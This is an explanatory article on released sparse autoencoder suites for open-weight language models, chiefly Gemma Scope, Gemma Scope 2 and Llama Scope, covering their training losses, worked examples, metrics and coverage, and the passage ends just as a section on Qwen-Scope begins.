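# Released sparse autoencoder suites for open-weight language models

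## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why publish one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a language model as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They are appealing because people can often tell what an entry stands for. For example, one entry may be active on mentions of a particular bridge and another on insecure computer code. Since 2024, several organisations have trained SAEs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and published them online. These organisations include Google DeepMind, a team at Fudan University, Alibaba's Qwen team and the company Goodfire. A published set of SAEs covering one model or model family is usually called a suite.

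### Activations, layers and sites

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture most language models use, each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, instead of overwriting the vector, and later layers take their input from this stream. The residual stream after any layer therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the sublayers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

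A model's activations are the vectors it computes as it processes a text. Its parameters stay fixed after training, while its activations change with every token. Training an SAE requires choosing a layer and a site within it: the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers all three sites in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for a total of 78 locations.

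Reading activations one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and fragments of code. The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. If most concepts are absent from most text, a model can give each concept its own direction and tolerate the overlaps, since two overlapping concepts seldom appear together. For *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on five features with only two dimensions to hold them, and the networks stored the extra features once these became rare enough. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models,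 and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise even in a network with more neurons than it needs. If the hypothesis is roughly right, the units worth reading are directions, and researchers have to find them without knowing beforehand what they are.

### The equations

An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x made up of n numbers:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

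x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_enc, adds a bias vector b_enc, and applies an activation function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, f, has M entries, with M much larger than n, and each entry is the strength of one latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by its strength, then adds the products and a second bias to give the reconstruction x̂. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the dictionary entry and "feature" for the concept inside the model that the latent is meant to match. Older papers use "feature" for both, which obscures the fact that a latent may not match the concept.

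Training adjusts the matrices, the biases and any thresholds to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents become active. The coefficient λ controls the tradeoff between accurate reconstruction and fewer active latents. Training requires a very large number of activations but no human labels.

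The first SAEs for language models used ReLU for σ, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and they penalised the sum of the strengths (the L1 penalty). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that a latent's value before σ acts is often slightly positive even when its concept is absent, and that ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also subtracts the same amount when the concept is present, so those strengths come out too low. The L1 penalty makes this worse because it penalises the size of the strengths as well as the number of active latents.

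Two newer rules, TopK and JumpReLU, separate the choice of active latents from the measurement of their strength. TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied it to language models. Because TopK guarantees sparsity, it needs no sparsity penalty, and the basic loss is just the reconstruction error. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. It leaves values above θ unchanged and sets values below θ to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Its penalty is the number of active latents.

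The number of active latents is hard to train on directly because a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves it unchanged, so the slope that training relies on is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the average loss over many activations does change smoothly with the threshold θ, and they estimate its slope from the values that fall in a narrow window around θ. In their tests on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity, and human raters found the latents about equally easy to interpret. They call the gain "mild", which seems fair. Google DeepMind's suites use JumpReLU and Fudan's Llama Scope uses TopK, but for someone choosing between suites, this difference matters less than which model each suite covers.

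### A worked example

Suppose the activation has three dimensions and the SAE has five latents, with the directions listed below. The rows of W_enc are the same five directions, both biases are zero, and every threshold is 0.5. (The Gemma Scope training runs also start with the same directions in both matrices, but the matrices diverge during training.) The activation on some token is x = (−0.8, −1.9, 1.0).

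| Latent | Direction | Value before threshold | Strength after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | 0.34 | 0 |

The encoder multiplies x by each latent's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. For latent 4 this gives 0.48 + 1.52 + 0 = 2.0. For latent 5 it gives 0 + 1.14 − 0.8 = 0.34, which is below the threshold. Two latents exceed the threshold, so L0 on this token is 2.

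The SAE reconstructs x by adding up the surviving directions in proportion to their strengths: 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) + 2.0 × (−0.6, −0.8, 0) = (−1.2, −1.6, 1.0). This differs from x by (0.4, −0.3, 0), so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, a little under 5% of x's squared length of 5.25. Latent 4 accounts for most of the first two coordinates at once, a pattern you would miss by reading the coordinates one by one.

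Latent 5 is a false alarm of the kind described above, slightly positive only because its direction overlaps with latent 4's. Plain ReLU would have kept it, raising L0 to 3 and lowering the error from 0.25 to 0.243. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per active latent, the loss is 0.45 with the threshold and 0.543 without it, so training favours fewer active latents here.

TopK with K = 2 would keep the same two latents here. On another token, with activation (0.1, 0.2, 3.0), only latent 3 exceeds the threshold, but TopK still keeps two latents, so it also keeps latent 2 at a strength of 0.2.

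### What counts as a good SAE

Width is the number of latents, five in the example and between about 16,000 and a million in the Gemma Scope suites. No width is ideal, because a wider SAE reconstructs better at the same sparsity but may split one general latent into several narrow ones. Width can also overstate how many latents are in use, since some never fire. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents, roughly 65% of which never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced that share to 7% in the largest OpenAI SAE, which had 16 million latents.

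L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat anything under 100 as reasonably sparse, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) aimed for values from 10 to 150 in the single-layer SAEs of *Gemma Scope 2*. If L0 is very low, the SAE loses information. As L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial and the list of active latents stops being useful.

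Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error of an SAE's reconstructions divided by the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the mean. There is no agreed threshold for a good score. The Anthropic SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, an FVU of 0.35 or less, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average.

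Delta loss measures how much the information missing from the reconstruction affects the model's predictions. Researchers replace the real activations with the reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token, ideally zero. Errors in the residual stream do more damage than errors in the output of one sublayer, because everything later in the model depends on the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across sites, but delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. Comparisons therefore make sense only within a site and at similar L0.

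Some papers convert delta loss into a percentage "recovered", where 0% is the loss with all activations at that site set to zero. This baseline inflates the SAE's score because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% by this measure, but Gao and colleagues report that with the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

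An SAE could score well on all of these measures and still explain nothing. With unlimited width, for example, it could assign a separate latent to every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with an L0 of 1. Both Gemma Scope papers state that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

### Related methods and kinds of model

A transcoder is structured like an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input, also using only a few active latents. Because it approximates the sublayer's computation rather than representing activations at a single point in the model, it helps researchers trace how one latent leads to another.

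Steering means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, as it runs. In the worked example, raising latent 4 from 2 to 5 would mean adding (−1.8, −2.4, 0) to x. The direction can come from an SAE or from another method. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained directly on activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is in French. The property must be chosen in advance, and training requires labelled examples. A probe takes little compute to train, which makes it the standard baseline for SAEs.

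A base model has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides its MLP sublayers into many parallel blocks and uses only some of them on each token, so it can have a very large number of parameters without running them all at once.

### Why publish one

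An SAE fits one site in one layer of one model, and its directions mean nothing in a model that arranges its activations differently. Models in the same family are a partial exception. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B disturbed the instruction-tuned version almost as little as SAEs made for it. Unrelated models each need their own SAEs, and without sharing, ten groups studying the same model would each have to repeat the same training run. Such duplication hardly matters for probes and steering vectors, which take little compute, but a full set of SAEs takes enough compute for it to matter.

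The large SAEs of early 2024 did not relieve this. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on a single middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a proprietary model whose size Anthropic did not disclose. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their largest SAE on GPT-4. They released their code, a set of SAEs for the much older and smaller GPT-2, and an online viewer for the GPT-4 latents. Outsiders could look at those latents but could not run them on new text or steer with them. Both uses require access to the model's activations, so an SAE is reusable only if the underlying model is open too.

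Publishing an SAE also gives researchers a common set of latents to study. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce quite different dictionaries, and Barez and colleagues found that the overlap is often less than half. A group that trains its own SAE may therefore be unable to find a latent that another group has described. If everyone downloads the same SAE, latent number 4,000 is the same for all of them, and anyone can check a claim about it.

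## What do Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 contain?

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025 for the next generation, Gemma 3. Both suites remain available.

### The first suite

The main release by Lieberum and colleagues contains more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million latents in total. Most of these SAEs cover two models, with two widths at each location. Gemma 2 2B has SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at all 78 locations. Gemma 2 9B has SAEs with 16,000 and 131,000 latents at all 126 locations, three in each of its 42 layers. Together, the two models account for 408 SAEs. The team also trained SAEs at several values of the sparsity coefficient λ so that users can choose a lower or higher L0, which brings the total to more than 2,000.

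Coverage outside the grids is limited. The 27B model has SAEs only on the residual stream after layers 10, 22 and 34. The 9B is the only instruction-tuned model with its own SAEs, which are also on the residual stream at three layers. The release also includes a series of SAEs at one middle layer of the 2B and 9B models, each twice as wide as the last, from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, for studying how general latents split into narrower ones.

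The emphasis on covering every layer comes from an interest in circuits, which are chains of components inside a model that together produce some behaviour. Tracing a circuit means finding which earlier latents cause which later ones. An SAE at a single middle layer is enough to detect a concept or steer with it, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the concept.

Suppose a model reads "The City of Light is" and a latent for France is active in the residual stream after layer 12. The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all sublayers so far, so the France direction came from one or more of these. A researcher can look for the source using SAEs trained on the sublayer outputs. If an attention sublayer added the direction, the model probably moved it from an earlier word. If an MLP sublayer added it, the model probably computed it at that position. At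 layers without SAEs, the researcher has to work with the raw vectors.

The attention SAEs take as input the activations just before the attention sublayer's final matrix multiplication, so users must multiply the SAEs' directions by that matrix before comparing them with residual stream directions. During training, DeepMind divided the activations at each site by a constant, because their typical size varies by orders of magnitude between sites. It then rescaled the finished SAEs to work on raw activations.

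### How the first suite performed

Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each, drawn from the same kind of text as the training data. They compared SAEs with different values of λ and plotted delta loss against L0. Allowing more active latents lowered the delta loss.

Lieberum and colleagues think that delta loss is higher on the residual stream because one sublayer usually contributes only a small part of the stream. Suppose an MLP sublayer's output accounts for 5% of the stream's squared length. An SAE with an FVU of 20% on that output introduces an error of only 1% of the stream's squared length, while an SAE with the same FVU on the stream itself introduces an error of about 20%. A fairly low FVU on the residual stream is therefore weak evidence that the model still behaves normally when the reconstruction replaces the stream.

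The results also varied with the type of text. Across sections of The Pile, a large public collection of text, the SAEs did the least damage on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training text, which followed the mostly English pretraining mix of the first Gemma generation. They did not test this by retraining on other languages, but the suite's reconstructions are likely to be worse on non-English text.

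Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. It was close to zero for the first few tokens and then rose quickly. For attention SAEs it levelled off after about 100 tokens, while for MLP SAEs it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Tests on very short prompts will therefore understate an SAE's error on longer text.

The Gemma Scope report relies on human ratings that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had collected for Gemma 2 9B to assess how readable individual latents are. The ratings covered JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs, the last of which use a separate calculation to decide which latents are active. All the SAEs had 131,000 latents, and the comparison covered every site at layers 9, 20 and 31. In a second test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict the latent's strength on each token, and the researchers correlated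 these predictions with the real strengths. Neither test showed a clear difference between the three types, though equal scores would also result if all three shared the same faults.

In a sample of 20,000 passages, most latents fired rarely, as intended, but every SAE in the 9B ladder had a cluster of latents that fired extremely often. The release also included one set of transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B, which raised the model's loss more than MLP SAEs with the same L0. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible causes, including a bug in one of the two implementations and the possibility that transcoders scale less well to modern models, but do not settle on one.

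### What the second suite covers

Gemma Scope 2 covers ten models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters. Every layer of every model has SAEs at all three sites, with widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 and target L0 values of 10 and 100. Each layer therefore has 12 SAEs, plus eight transcoders. Coverage increases most for the largest model, since the 27B model in the first suite had SAEs at only three locations. This coverage required storing roughly five times as many activations as the first suite did.

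McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with a finer selection of widths and L0 values at four layers of each model (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through). These include residual-stream SAEs with a million latents. For one combination of width and L0, they also released repeat runs with different random starting points, which help researchers check whether a latent recurs across training runs.

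McDougall and colleagues justify including the larger models by pointing out that some behaviours appear only at scale. Their example is C2S Scale, a 27B model that helped find a possible new pathway for cancer therapy. They did not train the suite on that model, so the example supports studying larger models but is not evidence of how well these SAEs explain them.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the four-layer selection for finding or steering features, particularly its residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60. For tracing circuits, it recommends the transcoders that cover every layer, possibly at the smaller width because the computation grows quickly. The same post mentions that the team has deprioritised basic research on SAEs, so the suite is more a service to people who still use them than a sign of growing confidence in the method.

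### Three changes to the training loss

The first change lets the team choose an L0 directly. In the first suite, the loss increased by λ for each active latent, and the L0 that resulted depended on the layer and the site. Gemma Scope 2 uses a penalty centred on a target, written L0*:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2 / L0*) (L0 − L0*)²

With a target of 50, the penalty for an SAE that uses 100 latents on a token is 100λ, the same as under the old penalty. It falls to 4λ at 60 latents and zero at 50, then rises to 4λ again at 40, so training now pushes L0 up when it is too low as well as down when it is too high. McDougall and colleagues say that the factor 2/L0* makes the slopes of the old and new penalties roughly match at twice the target. However, differentiating the formula gives a slope of 4λ there, against λ for the old penalty. The two penalties are equal in size at that point, but the new one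 pulls L0 towards the target more strongly than their description suggests. McDougall and colleagues also phase the penalty in over the first 50,000 training steps, up from 10,000 in the first suite.

The second change targets latents that fire too often. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so a penalty on L0 alone treats one latent that fires on half of all tokens the same as 50 latents that each fire on 1%. The 50 rare latents are usually more informative. McDougall and colleagues therefore added a second, smaller penalty on high-frequency latents. They estimate its slope with the same narrow-window method that JumpReLU training uses for L0.

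In a test on 50,000 passages, a strong version of this penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. However, Gemma 3 probably still has concepts that apply to more than a tenth of its text, such as "this text is in English". An SAE without frequent latents has to spread such a concept over several rarer latents or leave it in its reconstruction error.

The third change, Matryoshka training, addresses feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose the activation on the word "dog" is a + d, where a and d are perpendicular unit vectors, a for animals in general and d for what sets dogs apart. An SAE could represent this with an "animal" latent along a and a "dog" latent along d, for an L0 of 2. It could also point the dog latent along a + d and leave the animal latent off. The reconstruction is just as good and L0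 falls to 1, so the sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement. The animal latent then fires on cats and horses but not on dogs, and a researcher who uses it to detect animals would miss dogs without knowing it.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put the latents in a fixed order and require the early ones to reconstruct the activation by themselves. Leaving out the sparsity terms, the loss becomes a sum over several nested widths m:

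L = Σ ‖x − x̂(m)‖²

Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. In the dog example, suppose the smallest nested SAE contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. In the first arrangement, the animal latent contributes a, which leaves an error of d, with a squared length of 1. In the second, it contributes nothing, which leaves an error of a + d, with a squared length of 2. The second arrangement uses one fewer active latent but adds 1 to the squared error, so with a penalty of λ per active latent, the first arrangement has the lower loss whenever λ is below 1.

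This should produce general latents early in the order and specific ones later. McDougall and colleagues found partial support for this in the Gemma 3 1B SAEs, where early latents fire considerably more often than late ones, though not in strict order. DeepMind's announcement credits the technique with resolving "certain flaws" in the first suite, but the technical report gives no measurements of absorption to support that. The report also lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with the related splitting of general latents into narrow ones. Researchers who want to test this on Gemma 2 can use an outside release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which contains Matryoshka SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B.

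McDougall and colleagues also briefly trained a few SAEs and transcoders further with an added penalty. Ordinary training penalises reconstruction errors of the same size equally. The extra training also runs the model with the reconstruction in place and penalises any change in its next-token predictions. The team continually rescales this penalty to the size of the reconstruction error, so that one setting controls the balance between the two at any layer. This is meant to favour latents that affect the model's output over those that merely account for a lot of variation.

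### Tools for following computation across layers

Transcoders make circuits easier to trace because the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is linear when attention patterns are held fixed. The contributions to a latent therefore add up, and each has a definite size.

Part of what an MLP sublayer does is close to linear: it passes on some of its input rotated or rescaled. An ordinary transcoder has to spend latents on that part. A skip transcoder handles it with one extra matrix, W_skip, which goes straight from input to output:

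ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

Here ŷ is the predicted MLP output, and f holds the latents' strengths, which the encoder computes from the sublayer's input x. The latents can then be used for the parts of the calculation that a single matrix cannot represent. McDougall and colleagues released transcoders both with and without the extra matrix, and those with it had a lower FVU at the same L0. A small drawback is that whatever passes through W_skip, though simple to calculate with, is not broken down into a short list of labelled latents.

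A concept that stays in the residual stream from one layer to the next appears as a separate latent in each layer's SAE, and someone has to match these latents up. A crosscoder is trained on the joined activations of several layers, so that one latent can represent the concept in all of them. In Gemma Scope 2, each crosscoder covers the residual stream at the four selected layers. Each latent reads from one of these layers and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones. McDougall and colleagues call this design "weakly causal", and it prevents a latent from reconstructing an early activation with information the model had not yet computed.

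Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) apply the same idea to MLP sublayers. A CLT latent reads the residual stream just before one MLP sublayer and contributes to the predicted output of that sublayer and every later one. A calculation that the model spreads over ten layers can therefore appear as one latent. McDougall and colleagues compared CLTs with single-layer transcoders using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which latents influenced which others on a given prompt. In their example, which uses Gemma 3 1B and the unfinished prompt "The National Data Authority (N", fewer CLT latents than transcoder latents accounted for any given share of the total influence. One prompt is weak evidence, although Anthropic's researchers had found the same pattern in their own models.

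CLTs exist only for the 270M and 1B models because a CLT's decoder grows quickly with model size. If every layer has the same number of latents, separate transcoders for a 20-layer model need 20 blocks of decoder weights, one per layer. A CLT needs 210, because the latents at layer 1 need a block for each of the 20 layers, those at layer 2 need 19, and so on. A CLT for a 60-layer model needs 1,830 blocks, so the number of blocks grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Each block is also larger in a larger model, because the activations have more dimensions.

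The computation grows at the same rate if done naively. McDougall and colleagues cut this to roughly linear growth with code that skips inactive latents. The weights still have to be stored, so the team split them across many chips. They also assembled each multi-layer model from trained single-layer models instead of training it from scratch. Simply joining these produced many duplicates, since neighbouring layers often had latents for the same concept. The team therefore went through the layers in order, and for each latent they picked, they excluded the most similar ones in later layers. They then trained the combined model, starting with a high target L0 and lowering it over 50,000 steps. The latents of a crosscoder built this way stayed fairly close to their starting directions, which suggests that the single-layer SAEs had already found much of what the crosscoder needed.

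### SAEs for the chat models

For the instruction-tuned 9B model in the first suite, DeepMind put chat markers around ordinary pretraining documents, so the SAEs' training data had the format of a conversation but not its content. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each instruction-tuned Gemma model write its own responses. They then continued training the base model's SAEs on the activations from these conversations.

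Earlier DeepMind work had suggested that SAEs carry over fairly well from base to chat models, so starting the chat SAEs from the base SAEs saves time. Each latent in a chat SAE also begins as the latent with the same number in the base SAE, so researchers can compare the two to see how a concept changed when Google tuned the model for chat. The documentation is inconsistent about whether crosscoders have chat versions. The technical report says there is a chat version of everything it lists, while the model card by McDougall and colleagues mentions crosscoders only for base models but later describes a crosscoder folder for the 4B chat model.

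### How the two suites compare

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| SAEs at every layer and site | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruction-tuned |
| Selected layers only | 27B base and 9B instruction-tuned (three residual-stream layers each) | None |
| Widths at every layer | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | 16K and 262K |
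| Largest width | 1M (three layers of 2B and 9B) | 1M (four layers of every model) |
| Sparsity penalty | Fixed cost per active latent | Quadratic around a target L0, plus a frequency penalty |
| Matryoshka training | No | Yes |
| Transcoders | 2B base, no skip connection | Every model, with and without skip connection |
| Multi-layer models | None | Crosscoders on four layers; CLTs for 270M and 1B |
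| Text for chat SAEs | Pretraining documents in chat format | User prompts with the model's own responses |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 |

The licence allows anyone to reuse and adapt the SAEs, including commercially, as long as they give credit. It does not cover the language models, and Gemma 2 is released under Google's own licence.

It is hard to tell from DeepMind's evaluations how much better the second suite is, because the two suites are for different models and a difference in FVU or delta loss could come from the model or from the training method. The readability tests also changed. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used a language model instead of human raters. They showed it passages on which a latent fires and passages on which it does not, and asked it to write an explanation. The language model then had to use the explanation to sort a shuffled list of passages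 into the two groups. On Gemma 3 1B, rarely firing latents scored slightly higher than frequent ones. Wider SAEs and higher L0 values improved reconstruction without much effect on the scores, so users have little reason to choose a very sparse SAE just for readability.

The Gemma Scope 2 report also doesn't break down results by type of text. DeepMind trained these SAEs on text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, so the weakness on multilingual text may have shrunk, but the published results don't show whether it has.

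### Is there a suite for Gemma 4?

Google has since released Gemma 4, which according to Google DeepMind comes in five sizes, from the small E2B to a 31B model. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented the 12B version in June 2026. Google does not appear to have released a Gemma Scope for this generation. Its list of collections on Hugging Face includes Gemma 4 and Gemma Scope 2 but no SAEs for Gemma 4. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology requests, used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 but had to train its own SAE for Gemma 4 E2B.

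People outside DeepMind have begun releasing SAEs for Gemma 4. Neuronpedia's *Gemma 4 SAEs* (2026), a page on a website for browsing latents, shows a Matryoshka SAE with 65,000 latents for one layer of the E4B model, made by a group called Decode Research. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers one with 131,000 latents for a middle layer of the 31B model. *gemma-loupe*, by the developer rhizomatous, provides SAEs for all 35 text layers of E2B, trained on a billion tokens of English, a quarter of the smallest amount DeepMind used for any SAE in Gemma Scope. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* covers all 60 layers of the 31B model, with about 43,000 latents per layer. Kruger had two language models label 50 latents from each layer and then tested the labels on new text, where only 35.8% passed.

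All of these SAEs read only the residual stream, so they suit detection and steering better than circuit tracing. Most were also trained on base models, which is a greater drawback here than it was for Gemma 2. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, by atawfeek, reports that the Decode Research SAEs reconstructed activations from the chat version of E4B far worse than guessing the mean would have. Further training on chat activations fixed this.

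## What do Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and smaller releases add?

Both Gemma Scope suites cover only Google's models. In October 2024, a team at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes released Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team described Qwen-Scope, which covers seven of its own models. Individual researchers have filled some of the remaining gaps, often with autoencoders for a single layer of a single model.

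### What Llama Scope contains

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, covering 32 layers, four positions per layer and two widths. Three of the positions (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream) have ordinary SAEs, 192 in total, and the fourth has 64 transcoders. The widths are about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, or 8 and 32 times the 4,096 dimensions of the model's activations. The first Gemma Scope offered a similar grid for Gemma 2 9B but had transcoders only for the 2B model.

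Llama Scope's training text came from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Anyone can look up the kind of text a latent learned from, which isn't possible with Google's or Alibaba's private data.

### Three changes to TopK

TopK ranks latents by strength, but a latent's effect on the reconstruction also depends on the length of its decoder direction. The usual solution is to reset every direction to length 1 after each training step. Llama Scope instead lets the lengths vary and ranks latents by strength times length. If latent A has strength 2.0 and length 0.5, and latent B has strength 1.5 and length 1, B ranks higher because it contributes more to the reconstruction (1.5 against 1.0). Ranking by strength alone would favour A. After training, Llama Scope rescales every direction to length 1 and adjusts the encoder to compensate, so users can read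 a latent's strength directly.

It is unclear how much this helps. In a comparison by He and colleagues, the usual method explained at least 5 percentage points less of the variance, but they suspect that their implementation of it had bugs.

The second change is to lower K, the number of active latents per token, from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of training. When K was fixed at 50 from the start, the latents in a test SAE did not begin to fire until about a third of the way through training. Both versions ended with the same reconstruction error, so the change saves time but does not produce a better SAE.

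The third change comes after training, when the team replaces the TopK rule with a single threshold for the whole SAE, chosen so that an average of 50 latents per token exceed it. The table shows an example with K = 2 and a threshold of 1.0.

| Token | Latent strengths | Kept by TopK | Kept by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.1 | 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 |
| Second | 1.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5, 0.3 | 1.5 |

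Both rules keep two latents per token on average, but the threshold keeps more on the first token and fewer on the second. The threshold rule gives a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all latents, whereas Gemma Scope learns a separate threshold for each. He and colleagues compared the two rules on the residual-stream SAEs and found nearly identical reconstruction.

The threshold reduces the compute needed to monitor a few concepts while a model runs, because you can check each latent by itself. Under TopK, a latent can stay off merely because 50 others are stronger, so you have to calculate every latent to know whether a particular one fires.

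### How well Llama Scope performs

"Llama Scope" compares its TopK SAEs with older ones that use ReLU and an L1 penalty. At layers 7, 15 and 23 of the residual stream, the TopK SAEs explained at least as much variance with about 50 active latents as the older ones did with about 150. The wider SAEs reconstructed activations better than the narrower ones with the same number of active latents.

The explained variance at these layers was roughly 65% to 75%, but this figure is not 1 minus the FVU, because Llama Scope divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation without first subtracting the mean activation. Suppose the average squared length is 100, of which the mean accounts for 40, and the SAE's average squared error is 30. Llama Scope's formula gives 70% explained. The FVU divides the error by the remaining 60, which gives 0.5, or 50% explained. Llama Scope's formula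 therefore gives a higher score than 1 minus the FVU wherever the mean is large.

With the wider SAE at layer 15 in place, the model's loss rose by 0.162. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the model gave the correct next token about 15% less probability on (geometric) average. Zhengfu He and colleagues write that residual-stream SAEs generally did best on all their measures, but in their plots the rise in loss (delta loss) is at or below about 0.01 for most attention SAEs and many times higher for residual-stream SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2.

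The team tested interpretability by giving GPT-4o the 20 passages on which each latent fired most strongly. GPT-4o described the pattern and scored its clarity from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions). Across 768 latents, those from TopK and the older method scored about the same. The researchers also examined some latents themselves and judged about 10% to be uninterpretable. Both checks used only the strongest activations, so a latent could pass and still fire on unrelated text at lower strengths.

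The team also aimed to keep latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens below 2% of the total. With 50 active latents per token, the narrower SAEs would meet this target however badly training went. The latents' firing frequencies add up to 50, so fewer than 500 latents can fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and 500 is about 1.5% of the latents in those SAEs.

### Does a wider SAE find new concepts?

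One latent in the narrower SAE at layer 15 fires on historical events that harmed many people. To look for feature splitting around it, He et al. collected the latents with the most similar directions from this SAE, the wider one and an older-style one, 36 in total. GPT-4o's descriptions of them included world wars, pandemics, hurricanes and the Holocaust. Even the least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28, where 1 means the directions are identical. The highest value between any two random directions was about 0.10, so the cluster is not a product of chance.

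The wider SAE had a latent that fired only on Brexit. Its nearest match in the smaller SAEs was a general latent for historical movements. He et al. conclude that wider SAEs can learn new features instead of just memorising common combinations of existing ones. The example fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because they compared the Brexit direction only with single latents in the smaller SAEs. They did not test whether two or three latents together, such as those for Britain, the European Union and referendums, would reproduce it.

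### Llama Scope R1

In February 2025, the same group, under the name OpenMOSS, released SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by training Llama 3.1 8B on text from its much larger R1 model, so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. The SAEs read the residual stream and have 32,000 latents.

Llama Scope R1 has two versions. One used 400 million tokens of SlimPajama and 400 million of OpenR1-Math-220k, a set of worked mathematics problems, according to the configuration name on its Neuronpedia page. The other used 800 million tokens of mathematics, according to its own Neuronpedia listing. Both have the same model, site, width and amount of text, so researchers can compare them to see how training text changes a dictionary, which few other releases allow as cleanly.

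### What Qwen-Scope contains

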